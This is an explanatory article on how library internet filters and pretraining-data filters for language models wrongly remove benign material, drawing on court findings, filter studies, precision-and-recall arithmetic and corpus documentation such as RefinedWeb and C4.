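# Library internet filters and the filtering of AI training data: what gets removed by mistake and what it costs

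## What were library internet filters, and what does filtering training data mean?

An internet filter is a program that blocks web pages based on their address or content. Public libraries and schools in the United States began installing them in the late 1990s, mainly to block pornography. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now run related software on the web pages they collect to train their models and leave out whatever it flags.

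In both cases software does the sorting because there is too much material for people to review. *American Library Association v. United States* (Becker, 2002), the trial opinion in the main lawsuit over library filters, reports that the web held about two billion pages that search engines could in principle index, and that it grew by about 1.5 million pages a day. The Allen Institute for AI started from a far larger collection, 252.6 billion web documents, for the open model it describes in *Olmo 3* (2025).

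Most of the mistakes also go unnoticed. The companies that sold library filters kept their block lists secret and generally did not tell owners that their sites were blocked. Authors are not told when a filter removes their pages from training data either, and people who use the resulting model cannot see what was left out.

### How a library filter worked

When a library patron typed an address or clicked a link, the software checked the address against a control list, a catalog of web addresses that the vendor had compiled, before the page loaded. The lists of three leading vendors held between 200,000 and 600,000 addresses each. Vendors assigned every address to one or more of a product's 30 to 40 categories, and the library chose which categories to block. Cyber Patrol, one of the main products, had categories for "Adult/Sexually Explicit" and "Gambling" but also for sports, travel and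 religion. If the address was in a blocked category, the patron saw a denial screen instead of the page.

When a patron requested a page, the program looked up an existing classification instead of reading the page. A reviewer or another program had assigned that classification earlier, perhaps to an older version of the page. Some products allowed exceptions. In N2H2's filter, a library could turn on exceptions such as "Education" or "Medical", and a page tagged both "Sex" and "Education" would then open. Librarians could also add or remove single addresses for their own network, though they could not see the vendor's whole list.

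Libraries had practical reasons to want filters. By 2002, about 95% of American public libraries offered internet access, and about 14 million people used it there. Becker found that libraries worried about patrons and staff seeing pornography on someone else's screen, patrons stumbling on it by accident, and patrons, especially children, looking for it. In Tacoma, Washington, users aged 11 to 15 accounted for 41% of the filter's blocks in 2000. Some libraries also blamed explicit material for bad behavior in the building.

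The library in Greenville, South Carolina, tried other measures before requiring internet filters. In December 1999 the local press reported that adults were routinely using its computers to find pornography. The library installed privacy screens and recessed monitors, then removed the privacy screens and told staff to tap offenders on the shoulder. Reference librarians kept leaving. The board considered giving up internet access altogether but eventually made filtering mandatory. In June 2000 only about 7% of libraries with public internet access required adults to use a filter.

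In 2000 Congress passed the Children's Internet Protection Act, which tied two kinds of federal money to filtering: discounts on internet access, through a program called E-rate, and grants for library technology. According to the Federal Communications Commission's guide *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, a school or library that wants the discounts must certify that it blocks pictures that are obscene, are child pornography or, on computers that minors use, are harmful to minors. The American Library Association and others sued, challenging the provisions on public libraries, according to Education Week's *Classroom Technology* (2003). In May 2002 a three-judge federal court struck those provisions down under the First Amendment because filters blocked a great deal of lawful speech. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2003 by six votes to three. Chief Justice William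 Rehnquist, writing for four justices, likened filtering to a library's choice of books, as the Free Speech Center's *United States v. American Library Association* recounts. Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer also voted to uphold the law, mainly because an adult could ask the library to switch the filter off. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, calling the law a "statutory blunderbuss", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Web Porn Filters at Libraries Upheld*.

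The Act therefore stands, and filters became common. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* cites surveys from around that time that found filters in 95% of schools and 43% of public libraries.

### Where a filter sits in the training of a model

Developers build a language model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists data collection and curation first, then pretraining, then post-training. Pretraining is the largest stage. The model predicts the next piece of text, over and over, across an enormous quantity of writing, and the training software slightly adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections each time a prediction is off. The model acquires most of its knowledge of language and the world during this stage. Post-training then turns it into an assistant and teaches it, among other things,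 what to refuse.

The text used in the first stage of training is called the pretraining corpus. It comes mostly from the web, and open projects take most of theirs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers filter this text before pretraining begins, for several purposes at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions removing harmful content, duplicates, private and copyrighted material, and dangerous knowledge. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement on where safety research should go, singles out the scale of web datasets as an obstacle to curating them.

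*Olmo 3* describes how one set of training data was filtered. The developers started with 104 batches of Common Crawl and dropped every page whose address was on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. They then dropped pages that were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repetition, contained common spam phrases, or had no English text. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. The developers then sorted the remaining documents by topic and by a quality score, and about 3.15 billion web documents went into the final training mix. Much of what they removed was plainly junk or a copy of something else, so the totals are a poor measure of how much was removed by mistake. Removal is routine, however, because a page has to pass many tests to reach the model, and only some of those tests concern offensive content.

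Mistakes by a training filter are harder to notice than mistakes by a library filter. When a library filter blocked a page, the person who had just requested it saw a denial screen. A training filter runs once, on pages that nobody in particular has requested. If a chatbot later gives a thin answer about contraception, its user cannot tell whether a filter removed the good pages on the subject, the developers never collected them, or the model was trained on them but learned little.

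Developers can check how much useful text their filters remove. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, took useful factual pages from the top five results of a search and traced them through the data pipeline. Only 35% were in the final selection. Another 41% had never been in the raw collection, and the pipeline had removed the remaining 24%. The developers had therefore discarded about two in five of the useful pages they had collected. One cause was a small classifier that rejected documents a larger one ranked highly, and the model improved when the developers restored those documents.

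### How to measure the mistakes

A filter overblocks when it blocks or removes material outside its target, and underblocks when it lets through material inside the target. Both terms depend on how the target is defined, and people who judge the same filter often have different targets in mind. The Children's Internet Protection Act covers only pictures, under legal definitions that no vendor's category matched. David Biek, head librarian at Tacoma's main library, judged one sample of blocked pages by two standards. He found that 4% of the blocks were wrong under the library's own policy and 2% under the vendor's category definitions. Below, "benign" means anything outside the target, whatever its merits.

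Once the target is defined, every item falls into one of four groups. Items in the target are either *caught* (removed) or *missed* (kept), and benign items are either *wrongly removed* or *rightly kept*. The usual error measures are ratios calculated from the number of items in each group.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Precision | caught ÷ (caught + wrongly removed) |
| Recall | caught ÷ (caught + missed) |
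| Share of removals that are wrong | wrongly removed ÷ (caught + wrongly removed), which equals 1 − precision |
| Share of benign text removed (the false positive rate) | wrongly removed ÷ (wrongly removed + rightly kept) |

Geoffrey Nunberg, a linguist who testified for the libraries, explained precision and recall with a program that picks out dogs from a database of animal pictures. If it returns 100 pictures and 80 of them show dogs, its precision is 80%. If the database holds 200 dog pictures in all, its recall is 40%. Becker adopted this scheme and used "rate of overblocking" for the share of removals that are wrong, which is 20% in the dog example. Other writers report the false positive rate for the same kind of mistake. The two rates can differ enormously because the rate of overblocking divides the wrong removals by all removals, while the false positive rate divides them by everything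 that should have been kept.

The court encountered this problem in the figures for underblocking. Suppose a library's log of internet use contains 1,010 websites, 10 of which the filter should block. The filter blocks 8 of those 10 and nothing else. The standard calculation divides the 2 misses by the 10 sites that should be blocked, which gives an underblocking rate of 20% (one minus recall). Dividing the 2 misses by the 1,002 sites that the filter let through gives 0.2%. Both calculations are correct, but the second measures mainly how many harmless sites people visit. Even a filter that missed all 10 would have a rate of only about 1%.

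Becker invented the numbers to illustrate a real dispute. Cory Finnell, an expert witness for the government, had sampled the sites that filters let through at two libraries and used the second method to calculate underblocking rates of 0.6% and 1.2%. The court declined to rely on his rates.

A filter's operators can usually raise recall by accepting lower precision. If they block every page that contains the word "sex", they will miss little pornography but lose many other pages. If they block only pages with the phrase "free pictures of people having sex", they will lose few other pages but miss much more pornography. Favoring recall is sometimes reasonable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested how discussion of AI in training data affects a model's behavior, which required a corpus with almost no such discussion. Its keyword filter was designed for high recall, with low precision accepted,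 and flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. That is tolerable for an experiment, but the paper describes the method as likely unsuitable for training a model meant for real use.

Training corpora add a complication, which is that the target is usually rare. The following corpus is invented, with round numbers. It has 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 are pornographic, and a filter meant to remove pornography treats them like this:

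| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornographic | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Benign | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 18,900 | 981,100 | 1,000,000 |

The filter does well on two of the measures, with 90% recall and only 1% of benign text removed (9,900 of 990,000 documents), but 52% of its removals are wrong (9,900 of 18,900). Benign documents outnumber pornographic ones by 99 to 1, so even a 1% error rate is enough to make benign documents the majority of what it removes. If half the corpus were pornographic, a filter with the same rates would remove 450,000 pornographic documents and 5,000 benign ones, and only about 1% of its removals would be wrong.

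*SITO* (2026) tested a commercial service that flags harmful messages and estimated how it would perform if 1% of messages were harmful. In the three categories where the service had raised any false alarms, only 18% to 36% of its flags would be correct. In three other categories, it had flagged no harmless English messages. But the test included fewer than 120 harmless messages per category, so it could not rule out that the service wrongly flags as many as 3.2% of them, in which case about four in five flags would be wrong. A small test with no false alarms is therefore weak evidence of how a filter will perform on billions of documents.

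The 1% in the invented corpus is also an average, so some topics can lose a much larger share of their pages. Suppose the corpus includes 5,000 benign pages on sexual health, about 0.5% of the benign text, and these pages account for 1,500 of the 9,900 wrongly removed documents, or about 15%. This is plausible because such pages share much of their vocabulary with pornography. Sexual health would then lose 30% of its pages, while all other benign text would lose 8,400 of 985,000 documents, or 0.85%. The overall rate would still be exactly 1%.

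None of the overall measures would show this, so a developer has to label documents by subject and calculate the share of benign text removed from each. The share of removals that are wrong is useful to a library patron whose page has been blocked, because it gives the odds that the block was a mistake. But a model has to learn about a subject from the text that remains, so for training data the share of benign text lost within that subject is more useful.

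Developers give separate treatment to subjects that matter to their product. The AI company Reflection built its Beam model for coding and reasoning, and according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), domain-specific curation preserved valuable text on science, mathematics and code.

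## What did library filters block by mistake, and why?

Library filters blocked cancer clinics, gay and lesbian groups, churches, political candidates and sports clubs as pornography. Some of these sites shared words with pornography, but many had nothing to do with sex. Both kinds of mistake came largely from how vendors compiled their lists. The trial court in the library lawsuit heard evidence about this from the makers of Cyber Patrol (SurfControl), Bess (N2H2) and SmartFilter (Secure Computing). The tests at the trial also covered a fourth product, Websense.

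### How vendors built their lists

Vendors first collected addresses likely to fit one of their categories, a step the court called harvesting. According to Becker, they typed keywords into search engines, followed links from directories of sexual sites, looked through newly registered domain names, bought lists from other companies and read their own customers' logs. Gaps in this step mostly explain what filters missed. Search engines had indexed only about half of the pages they could in principle reach, and they searched text, so they would not find a page of explicit pictures with no words.

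Vendors then sorted the addresses, and most of the overblocking began at this step. The simplest method was to look for keywords. *Internet Filters* (Heins, Cho and Feldman, 2006), a review of filter tests for the Brennan Center for Justice, lists some of the resulting mistakes. Several filters blocked the official site of Dick Armey, then majority leader of the House of Representatives, because of his first name. SurfWatch blocked the Archie R. Dykes Medical Library at the University of Kansas. CYBERsitter blocked an Amnesty International report that "at least 21" people had been killed or wounded in Indonesia, presumably because pornographic sites use similar words to state a minimum age.

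Some vendors also used statistical classifiers. A vendor gave the program a training set of documents that people had sorted into groups, and a list of features that might distinguish the groups, such as certain words or how close together they appeared. The program calculated a weight for each feature and used the weights to estimate the probability that a new page belonged to a category. Language model developers use classifiers built on the same principle.

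The court found that these programs missed distinctions that would be obvious to a person. Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student and systems administrator, testified for the plaintiffs. His *Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman* describes a company that stripped varnish from wooden furniture and had the word "strippers" in its domain name, which Cyber Patrol and Websense both classed as a sexual site. SmartFilter and Cyber Patrol did the same to Red Hot Mama, a California event planner. Because these sites were small and their business was plain, Edelman concluded that nobody had looked at them.

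Vendors advertised that a person checked every site, but they employed few reviewers. SurfControl had about 40, some of them part-time, N2H2 had 12 and Secure Computing had 8. N2H2 expected its reviewers to get through about 50 sites an hour, or one every 72 seconds. At that speed, all 12 together could have reviewed 4,800 sites in an eight-hour day, and they had other duties too. N2H2 also added some sites to its "Pornography" category on a program's recommendation alone. Becker expected hurried reviewers to make mistakes out of boredom and to err on the side of caution by blocking anything that might offend a customer.

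Reviewers could also treat the same words differently depending on who published them. Peacefire, a group opposed to filtering, copied anti-gay statements from the sites of four prominent conservative organizations onto four small free sites, then anonymously asked Websense's maker to review those sites. The company agreed to block three as hate speech. Heins and colleagues report that the company refused to block the organizations' own sites when Peacefire revealed where the statements came from.

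To save time, reviewers usually looked at a site's front page, and sometimes a few others, then gave every page on the site the same label regardless of its content. All three vendors put the entire Playboy site in a sexual category, including its text interviews with politicians. A few pages could also determine the label for a whole site. N2H2 classed every page of Salon.com, a magazine of news and culture, as "Sex, Profanity" because it ran a regular column on sexual issues. N2H2 also blocked an article about compulsive hair pulling on a health site. Nunberg, the linguist who testified about how filters work, thought this was probably because other articles on the site dealt with sexual health.

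Filters blocked some sites because they shared a server with an unrelated site that was blocked. Every web server has a numeric address, called an IP address, and a hosting company can run thousands of sites from one server. A vendor that blocks the server's IP address blocks all of them. In 2003 Edelman looked up more than 20 million sites and found that 87% shared their IP address with at least one other site, and 70% with at least 49 others. One server hosted both a site about phone-sex jobs and a Christian news site. Edelman did not identify which products blocked by IP address, so these figures measure how many sites were at risk, not how many were blocked.

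Vendors blocked some useful services on purpose because patrons could use them to get around the filter and reach any page on the web. A translation site, for example, fetches a page and displays it under its own address, which is not on the control list. A search engine's stored copies of old pages also appear under the search engine's address. Bess blocked Google's and AltaVista's translation services for this reason, and at one point it blocked Google's entire image search as pornography. Almost everything a patron might have wanted from these services was harmless.

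Once a site was on a list, vendors rarely looked at it again. N2H2 generally did so only when a customer complained, and SurfControl only when its staff had time. Meanwhile, site owners rewrote their pages, closed their sites or gave up their addresses to new owners. At the trial, the plaintiffs showed Cory Finnell, the government's expert, screenshots of some sites he had judged to be correctly blocked. The screenshots contained only harmless material, and he said the sites must have changed since his review. If he was right, a filter that kept its old labels for those sites would have been blocking them by mistake.

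### What the trial studies measured

Finnell tested filters on the sites that library patrons had tried to visit. He used 2001 logs from three libraries, in Tacoma, Washington (one month), Westerville, Ohio (three days), and Greenville, South Carolina (two weeks). He and three others then compared each blocked site with the vendor's definition of the category.

| Library | Filter | Blocked sites judged | Wrongly blocked | Share of removals that are wrong |
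|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma | Cyber Patrol | 836 | 53 | 6.3% |
| Westerville | Websense | 185 | 27 | 14.6% |
| Greenville | N2H2 | 1,607 | 87 | 5.4% |

Finnell originally judged 154 of the 1,674 blocked sites he reviewed in Greenville, about 9%, to be mistakes. He lowered the rate to 5.4% to allow for errors that N2H2 had since corrected, apparently by leaving 67 sites out of the count. A patron who tried to visit one of those 67 sites in August would still have been blocked.

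Becker thought all three rates were too low. Patrons knew that a filter was running and may have avoided borderline sites, which are the ones a filter is most likely to get wrong. Finnell saved no copies of the pages, so nobody could check his judgments. He also counted each site once, however many times patrons had asked for it, which reduced Tacoma's 2,812 blocked requests to 895 sites, 59 of which he could not open. The court therefore treated his results as minimum estimates.

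Nunberg argued that the true rates were several times higher. He said that counting every page patrons had requested would put the share of wrong blocks above 50% in Tacoma and Westerville. He put Greenville's at 20% or more, because Finnell had accepted as correct the blocks on sites such as an Icelandic internet provider and *The Journal of Contemporary Obituaries*. Counting requests is closer to what patrons experienced, but a few people repeatedly trying the same site can change the result a lot. Finnell's method has the opposite fault, because it counts a wrongly blocked popular site no more than an obscure one.

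Even so, Finnell's rate for Tacoma was about three times the 2% that David Biek had found there a year earlier by the same standard. Biek had randomly sampled 786 addresses from 3,733 blocks, but he kept neither his raw data nor copies of the pages, so the court could not tell how reliable his figure was.

To find wrongly blocked sites, Edelman started with sites that Yahoo's web directory had filed under subjects far from sex, such as government, and added sites that Google listed as related. The plaintiffs' lawyers also asked him to include some sites and leave out others. Between February and October 2001, he ran more than 500,000 addresses through Cyber Patrol, N2H2, SmartFilter and Websense, each set to block only its sexual categories. He found 6,777 that at least one of the four blocked, and saved copies of most of these pages within hours.

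The four products mostly blocked different pages. All four blocked only 398 of the 6,777 pages, while 5,390 were blocked by just one. N2H2 alone blocked 4,961, even though Edelman had switched on its exceptions for educational and medical sites. Yahoo had filed 2,853 of the pages under business and only 87 under health, but without knowing how many sites of each kind he tested, we can't tell whether health sites were less likely to be blocked.

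Joseph Janes, who taught at the University of Washington's Information School, then checked whether the blocked pages were worth having. He drew a random sample from Edelman's list and had 16 reviewers, most of them current or former students at the school, judge 699 sites. They asked whether a site resembled material already in libraries, whether a librarian with unlimited money and space would want it, or whether they would refer a patron to it. Two less experienced reviewers looked at each site. If both said yes, the site passed; otherwise it went to a more experienced reviewer.

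Janes's team judged 474 sites, or 67.8%, suitable for a library and 165 unsuitable, and could not find the other 60. The government objected that the procedure rechecked every "no" but never a site with two "yes" judgments, which would tend to raise the number judged suitable. It also pointed out that the result applied only to Edelman's list. Becker accepted both points. Another difficulty is that a site can be useful to a library and still fit a vendor's definition of "Nudity".

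The court discounted the result but still found that the filters had wrongly blocked at least a few thousand of the pages, whether judged by the Act, the vendors' own categories or Janes's standard. SurfControl later removed most of its blocks on the published list, which supported that finding. Edelman had tested only about one in every 4,000 pages that search engines could index. Even supposing he had picked the pages most likely to be wrongly blocked, the court concluded that each product wrongly blocked at least tens of thousands of pages.

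Many of those pages had no obvious connection to sex. All four products blocked a site about bad breath and the home page of the Sydney University Australian Football Club. N2H2 blocked a fly-fishing outfitter in Alberta as pornography and a Buddhist nun's plans for a nunnery as nudity. Cyber Patrol blocked a Christian orphanage in Honduras as sexually explicit, and Websense put a cancer center in Louisiana in its "Sex" category. The court could seldom tell why, though some addresses suggest a possible reason. For example, N2H2 classed an allergy guide with the domain name "x-sitez" as pornography.

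A test that uses only words likely to confuse a filter will miss such errors. Chris Lemmons of eTesting Labs, another government expert, searched for phrases such as "breast feeding" and "safe sex" and chose 99 acceptable sites that a filter might block by mistake. The five filters he tested blocked between 0% and 9% of them. The court gave his study little weight because the sites were neither randomly selected nor typical of what patrons visit. Edelman added that Lemmons had relied on the first results from a search engine, where filters perform best. When Edelman ran one of Lemmons's searches for pornography, filters blocked an average of 86% of the first 100 results but 79% of the last 95.

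### How much health information filters blocked

In December 2002 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* by Richardson, Resnick and colleagues. The study measured how much information on one subject, health, filters removed, which the trial studies had not done. The researchers imitated the way teenagers search the web, using six search terms for pornography and 24 for health. The health terms covered topics unrelated to sex (such as diabetes), topics involving sexual parts of the body (such as breast cancer), topics related to sex (such as preventing pregnancy) and controversial topics (such as abortion).

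The researchers entered these terms into six search engines and collected 3,987 sites. Two raters found health information on 2,467 of them, pornography on 516 and neither on 1,004. The researchers added 586 health sites that Yahoo and Google recommended for teenagers. They then tested six filters common in schools and libraries and one made for homes, America Online's parental controls.

They tested the six school and library products at three settings. The mildest generally blocked only pornography. The middle one was also meant to block nudity, illegal drugs and weapons, and the strictest blocked every category that a school or library might plausibly choose to block. The table shows the average for the six products. The figures for sexual search terms at the two higher settings come from PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) and from Heins and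 colleagues.

| Setting | Pornography blocked | All health sites blocked | Non-pornographic sites blocked in searches such as "safe sex", "condoms" and "gay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 87% | 1.4% | about 10% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 20–27% |
| Strictest | 91% | 24% | 50–60% |

The setting mattered much more than the product. At the mildest setting, the best product blocked 0.6% of health sites and the worst blocked 2.3%. Switching from the mildest setting to the strictest blocked another 4% of the pornographic sites and about another 23% of the health sites. For the sites in the study's searches, that would be about 20 more pornographic sites and 560 more health sites.

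Filters also blocked more of the sites that came up in searches for "safe sex" or "condoms" than in searches for "birth control" or "herpes", according to the Associated Press' *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites*. All four terms are about sexual health, so a teenager's chance of finding a page depended partly on the words its author had used.

At the mildest setting, the filters mistakenly blocked a health site for gay men and lesbians and a page on sexually transmitted diseases from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. At the middle setting, they also blocked a directory of suicide-prevention hotlines and a site about lung cancer. At the strictest setting, they blocked the American Academy of Pediatrics' guide to breastfeeding and a federal page about diabetes. The products made different mistakes, so more sites were blocked by at least one product than the averages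 show. At the mildest setting, 33% of the health sites that came up in searches for "safe sex" were blocked by at least one product.

Supporters of filters had some reason to welcome these results. The Kaiser Family Foundation (KFF), a health charity that paid for the study, concluded in *See No Evil* (2002) that filters could block pornography without greatly hindering health searches unless a school or library used the strictest settings. "The message is, a little filtering is probably OK," said Victoria Rideout, a Kaiser vice president who co-wrote the study. David Burt, a spokesman for N2H2, said the study had "laid to rest" the argument that pornography filters also block health information, according to KHN's *Internet Filters Often Block Sex Education Sites, Study Says*. The researchers thought misspelled searches, poor search skills and uneven search engines kept teenagers from health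 information more than mild filtering did.

That is a fair reading for someone looking up diabetes with a mild filter, but few institutions used one. Of 20 school districts and library systems with filters in a related poll, only one had chosen the mildest setting, according to California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds*. The average also includes many topics that filters rarely misclassified as pornography. For sexual health, the mildest setting blocked roughly one site in ten.

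How much harm this did depends on whether people could find the same information elsewhere. Judith Krug of the American Library Association said that filters were fine for parents to use at home but not in institutions that might be a child's only source. Caroline Richardson, the study's lead author, said that the people least likely to have internet access at home were also at the highest risk for some of the conditions they might need to look up. The study did not settle the question because it counted blocked sites, not failed searches. In an earlier Kaiser survey, nearly half of the 15- to 17-year-olds who had looked for health information online said a filter had blocked them from a site that was not pornographic, though they were judging sites they had not been able to open.

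A European test from 2001 found a similar concentration of mistakes. Sylvie Brunessaux and colleagues ran ten filters on 2,794 pornographic and 1,655 harmless addresses in five languages. On average, the filters blocked 9% of the harmless sites, but 19% of those on sex education and 22% of those on gay and lesbian issues. Optenet blocked the most pornography, 79%, but also blocked 73% of the gay and lesbian sites. These figures probably overstate how much was blocked by accident, because the researchers used each product's most restrictive settings. Heins and colleagues point out that many filters at those settings were designed to block sex education and gay and lesbian sites.

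In a broader test of schoolwork, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2003), a digital-rights group, searched for topics from the official curriculums of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina. It ran the results, nearly a million pages including duplicates, through Bess and SurfControl's filter. In the configurations the researchers thought schools were most likely to use, the filters blocked between 0.36% and 3.24% of the pages. The filters had put between a third and a half of the blocked pages in the wrong category. For example, SurfControl had classed a guide to punctuation as sexually explicit, and the researchers wondered whether the word "period" was the reason.

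EFF also reported a much higher figure, that 97% to 99% of the blocks were unjustified, but it counted a block as correct only if the page met the narrow definitions in the Children's Internet Protection Act. The software had put many of the other pages in the right category, but one unrelated to pornography. Bess, for instance, blocked a page about a school's community partners because it fell under "Free Pages", a category for sites on free hosting services. The higher figure therefore mostly reflects how much schools had chosen to block beyond what the law required, and the lower figure is the better measure of how often the software misjudged a page.

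### Evidence since 2003

Search engines soon had their own filters. In *Empirical Analysis of Google SafeSearch* (2003), Edelman compared filtered and unfiltered results for about 2,500 searches and found 15,796 addresses that SafeSearch had left out. He concentrated on pages likely to have been omitted by mistake, so the total is not an error rate. The missing pages included congress.gov, the White House drug-policy office and a chemistry class at Middlebury College. About 27% of the omissions were unrelated to content, because SafeSearch left out any page for which Google had no stored copy, even if the only reason was that the site had been briefly offline.

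Later work supported Edelman's suspicion that filters perform better on popular sites. When patrons sued the North Central Regional Library District in Washington State over its filter, Bennett Haselton tested the software for the lawsuit on a random sample of domains. Resnick, who co-wrote the JAMA study and was a paid expert for the library, objected that Haselton had judged the sites by himself and that the sample did not include even Google or Yahoo. Resnick expected the vendor to have taken more care with popular sites, and his own study of the sites patrons visited confirmed that the filter made fewer errors on them. This is more reassuring for libraries than for developers of language models, because web crawls collect obscure pages as well as popular ones.

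In 2011, the American Civil Liberties Union began a campaign called Don't Filter Me against school filters that blocked supportive sites for gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender students. In 2012, it won a lawsuit against a Missouri school district that used a "sexuality" filter. The filter blocked positive material about these students' lives but let through sites that the Children's Internet Protection Act prohibits, according to *Recognizing and Resisting Censorship in Online Safety Bills*. The category was at fault as well as the software, because a school that blocked the category would lose some supportive sites even if the software sorted every page as designed.

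Similar complaints continued as the products changed. In 2024 The Markup, a technology news outlet, reported that school filters used broad categories that often blocked educational material and support services. The blocked sites included NASA, Planned Parenthood and the Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among young gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. The report shows that such blocks still happen, but it gives no rate to compare with the JAMA study's.

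The most recent figures come from a poll of 1,001 American parents who used filters at home. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, commissioned the poll in January 2025, and *Parents' Survey* (Tutor, 2025) reports the results. Of these parents, 56% said their filter blocked too much medical information, 53% said the same of information about healthy relationships, and 65% of information about drugs and alcohol. Yet 51% said the software worked all of the time. The pollsters asked for parents' impressions and did not test any software, so the percentages don't measure how many pages the filters blocked by mistake. Tutor notes that the last published study of how well filters work came out in Britain in 2017.

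## How do AI developers filter text before training?

Some AI developers have used the same filters as schools and search engines. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, note that DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch to remove explicit pages from the training data for Gopher, its 2021 language model. Edelman had cataloged SafeSearch's omissions in 2003. Other developers rely on a list of web addresses that schools use to control internet access. Developers also remove pages based on their words, layout, high toxicity scores or low quality scores. More recently, they have begun using language models to judge a page's subject or content.

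Two invented passages help show what each kind of filter can distinguish. The first opens a pornographic story: "She locked the bedroom door, let her robe fall and pulled her husband onto the bed." The rest of the story is sexual throughout but avoids crude and anatomical words. The second comes from a sexual-health leaflet: "Put the condom on when the penis is erect, before any vaginal, anal or oral sex." The outcomes below are inferred from how the filters work, since nobody has run these passages through the actual software.

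### URL blocklists

A URL blocklist works like a library filter's control list, except that the software drops a matching page from the corpus. Checking addresses takes little computation, so developers usually do it first.

Many open corpora rely on UT1, a set of lists that the University of Toulouse 1 Capitole in France maintains, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Blacklists UT1*. Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, describe the lists as organized by theme, such as adult sites, gambling and blogs, and usually used to control internet access in schools. People and programs both contribute addresses, and Fabrice Prigent updates the lists two or three times a week. The adult list had about 3.7 million entries. Abadji and colleagues used the adult list only to label pages in OSCAR, a multilingual corpus made from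 Common Crawl, so anyone training a model on OSCAR could decide whether to drop those pages.

The developers of RefinedWeb, a corpus made for the Falcon language models, used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains to delete pages. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) links to the Toulouse university's page as the source, so the list was UT1. The developers selected ten of its categories, including gambling, dating and phishing, though adult sites made up about 99% of the entries.

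The developers also checked the list for mistakes by running it over 832 million pages, of which it matched 6.04 million (0.73%). They inspected every entry that had matched more than 4,000 pages and took the harmless ones off the list, including blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites. There were fewer than 100 of these domains, but they accounted for a significant share of the matched pages. Checking only the largest entries was an efficient way to recover text, but it would not have helped a wrongly listed clinic with 200 pages. Library filters also made more of their mistakes on obscure sites than on popular ones.

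RefinedWeb's second filter looked for words in the address itself, using three lists:

- A page was out if its address contained a string from the strictest list anywhere, even inside a longer word. These were strings with only one plausible meaning, such as "groupsex".
- A page was also out if its address contained a whole word from the second list, such as "porn".
- Words on the third list, such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort", counted only if the address contained at least two of them.

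The developers kept "ass" off the strictest list because it occurs in "massachusetts", and they allowed a single occurrence of "dick" to protect medical and legal pages. That rule would probably have let through Dick Armey's site, which several library filters had blocked, but it would not protect a charity's advice page with both "sex" and "escort" in its address.

The filter treats every page on a domain alike, as the vendors did when they labeled all of Playboy's site as sexual. Its decisions on the two passages therefore depend on where they were published. It correctly removes the story if it is on a listed pornography site and keeps the leaflet if it is on a clinic's site. But if the story is on a blogging platform and the leaflet is in the health section of an adult site, the filter keeps the story and removes the leaflet.

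Penedo and colleagues accepted this limitation because they thought filtering based on the text would be worse. Earlier audits had found that word lists removed too many legal and medical pages and that classifiers removed too much writing by minorities.

Later developers adopted the same list. FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), cites UT1 as its blocklist. *FineWeb2* (2025) extends the same filtering step to other languages, and *GneissWeb* (2025) starts from FineWeb's pages, so it also lacks whatever the list removed. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes dropping addresses that were tagged using UT1 in another corpus, RedPajama. As recently as July 2026, *From Data to Device* reported using the list for a German model designed to run on phones.

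The library filters that Edelman tested mostly blocked different pages, but when many corpora use the same blocklist, a page listed by mistake can be missing from all of them. An up-to-date list can also wrongly remove old pages. FineWeb's pages date from 2013 to 2024, so they could include pages that a sports club published years before a pornographer took over its domain, and a current list can remove them.

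Developers differ on how many mistakes they will accept. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that rejects any domain found in any UT1 category, which removed 0.26% of the text. The rejected domains include blogs, unless the developers left some categories out. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) added whole sites to the list if more than a small share of their pages contained forbidden expressions, and acknowledged that this blocked many harmless sites to catch more harmful ones. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus of minority languages, labeled pages with UT1 but removed none, mainly because of the list's false positives.

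The list also misses a lot. FineWeb's developers acknowledge that many toxic pages remain, and *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) found whole groups of adult spam pages in the Slovak part of FineWeb2.

### The C4 word list

AI developers can filter training text with a word list, much as library vendors used keyword matching. The best-known list comes from Shutterstock, a stock photography company, which compiled it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. According to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the test for including a word was "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Listing a word by mistake matters little for that purpose, because customers can still type it into the search box.

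The developers of C4 used the list much more harshly. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced the corpus, states that they removed any page containing any word on the list, so one match was enough to remove a page, whatever the rest of it was about.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the corpus with and without this step for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), and comparing the two versions shows what the list removed. The "removed" row and the averages below are calculated from the paper's totals.

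| | Documents | Tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed by the word list | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

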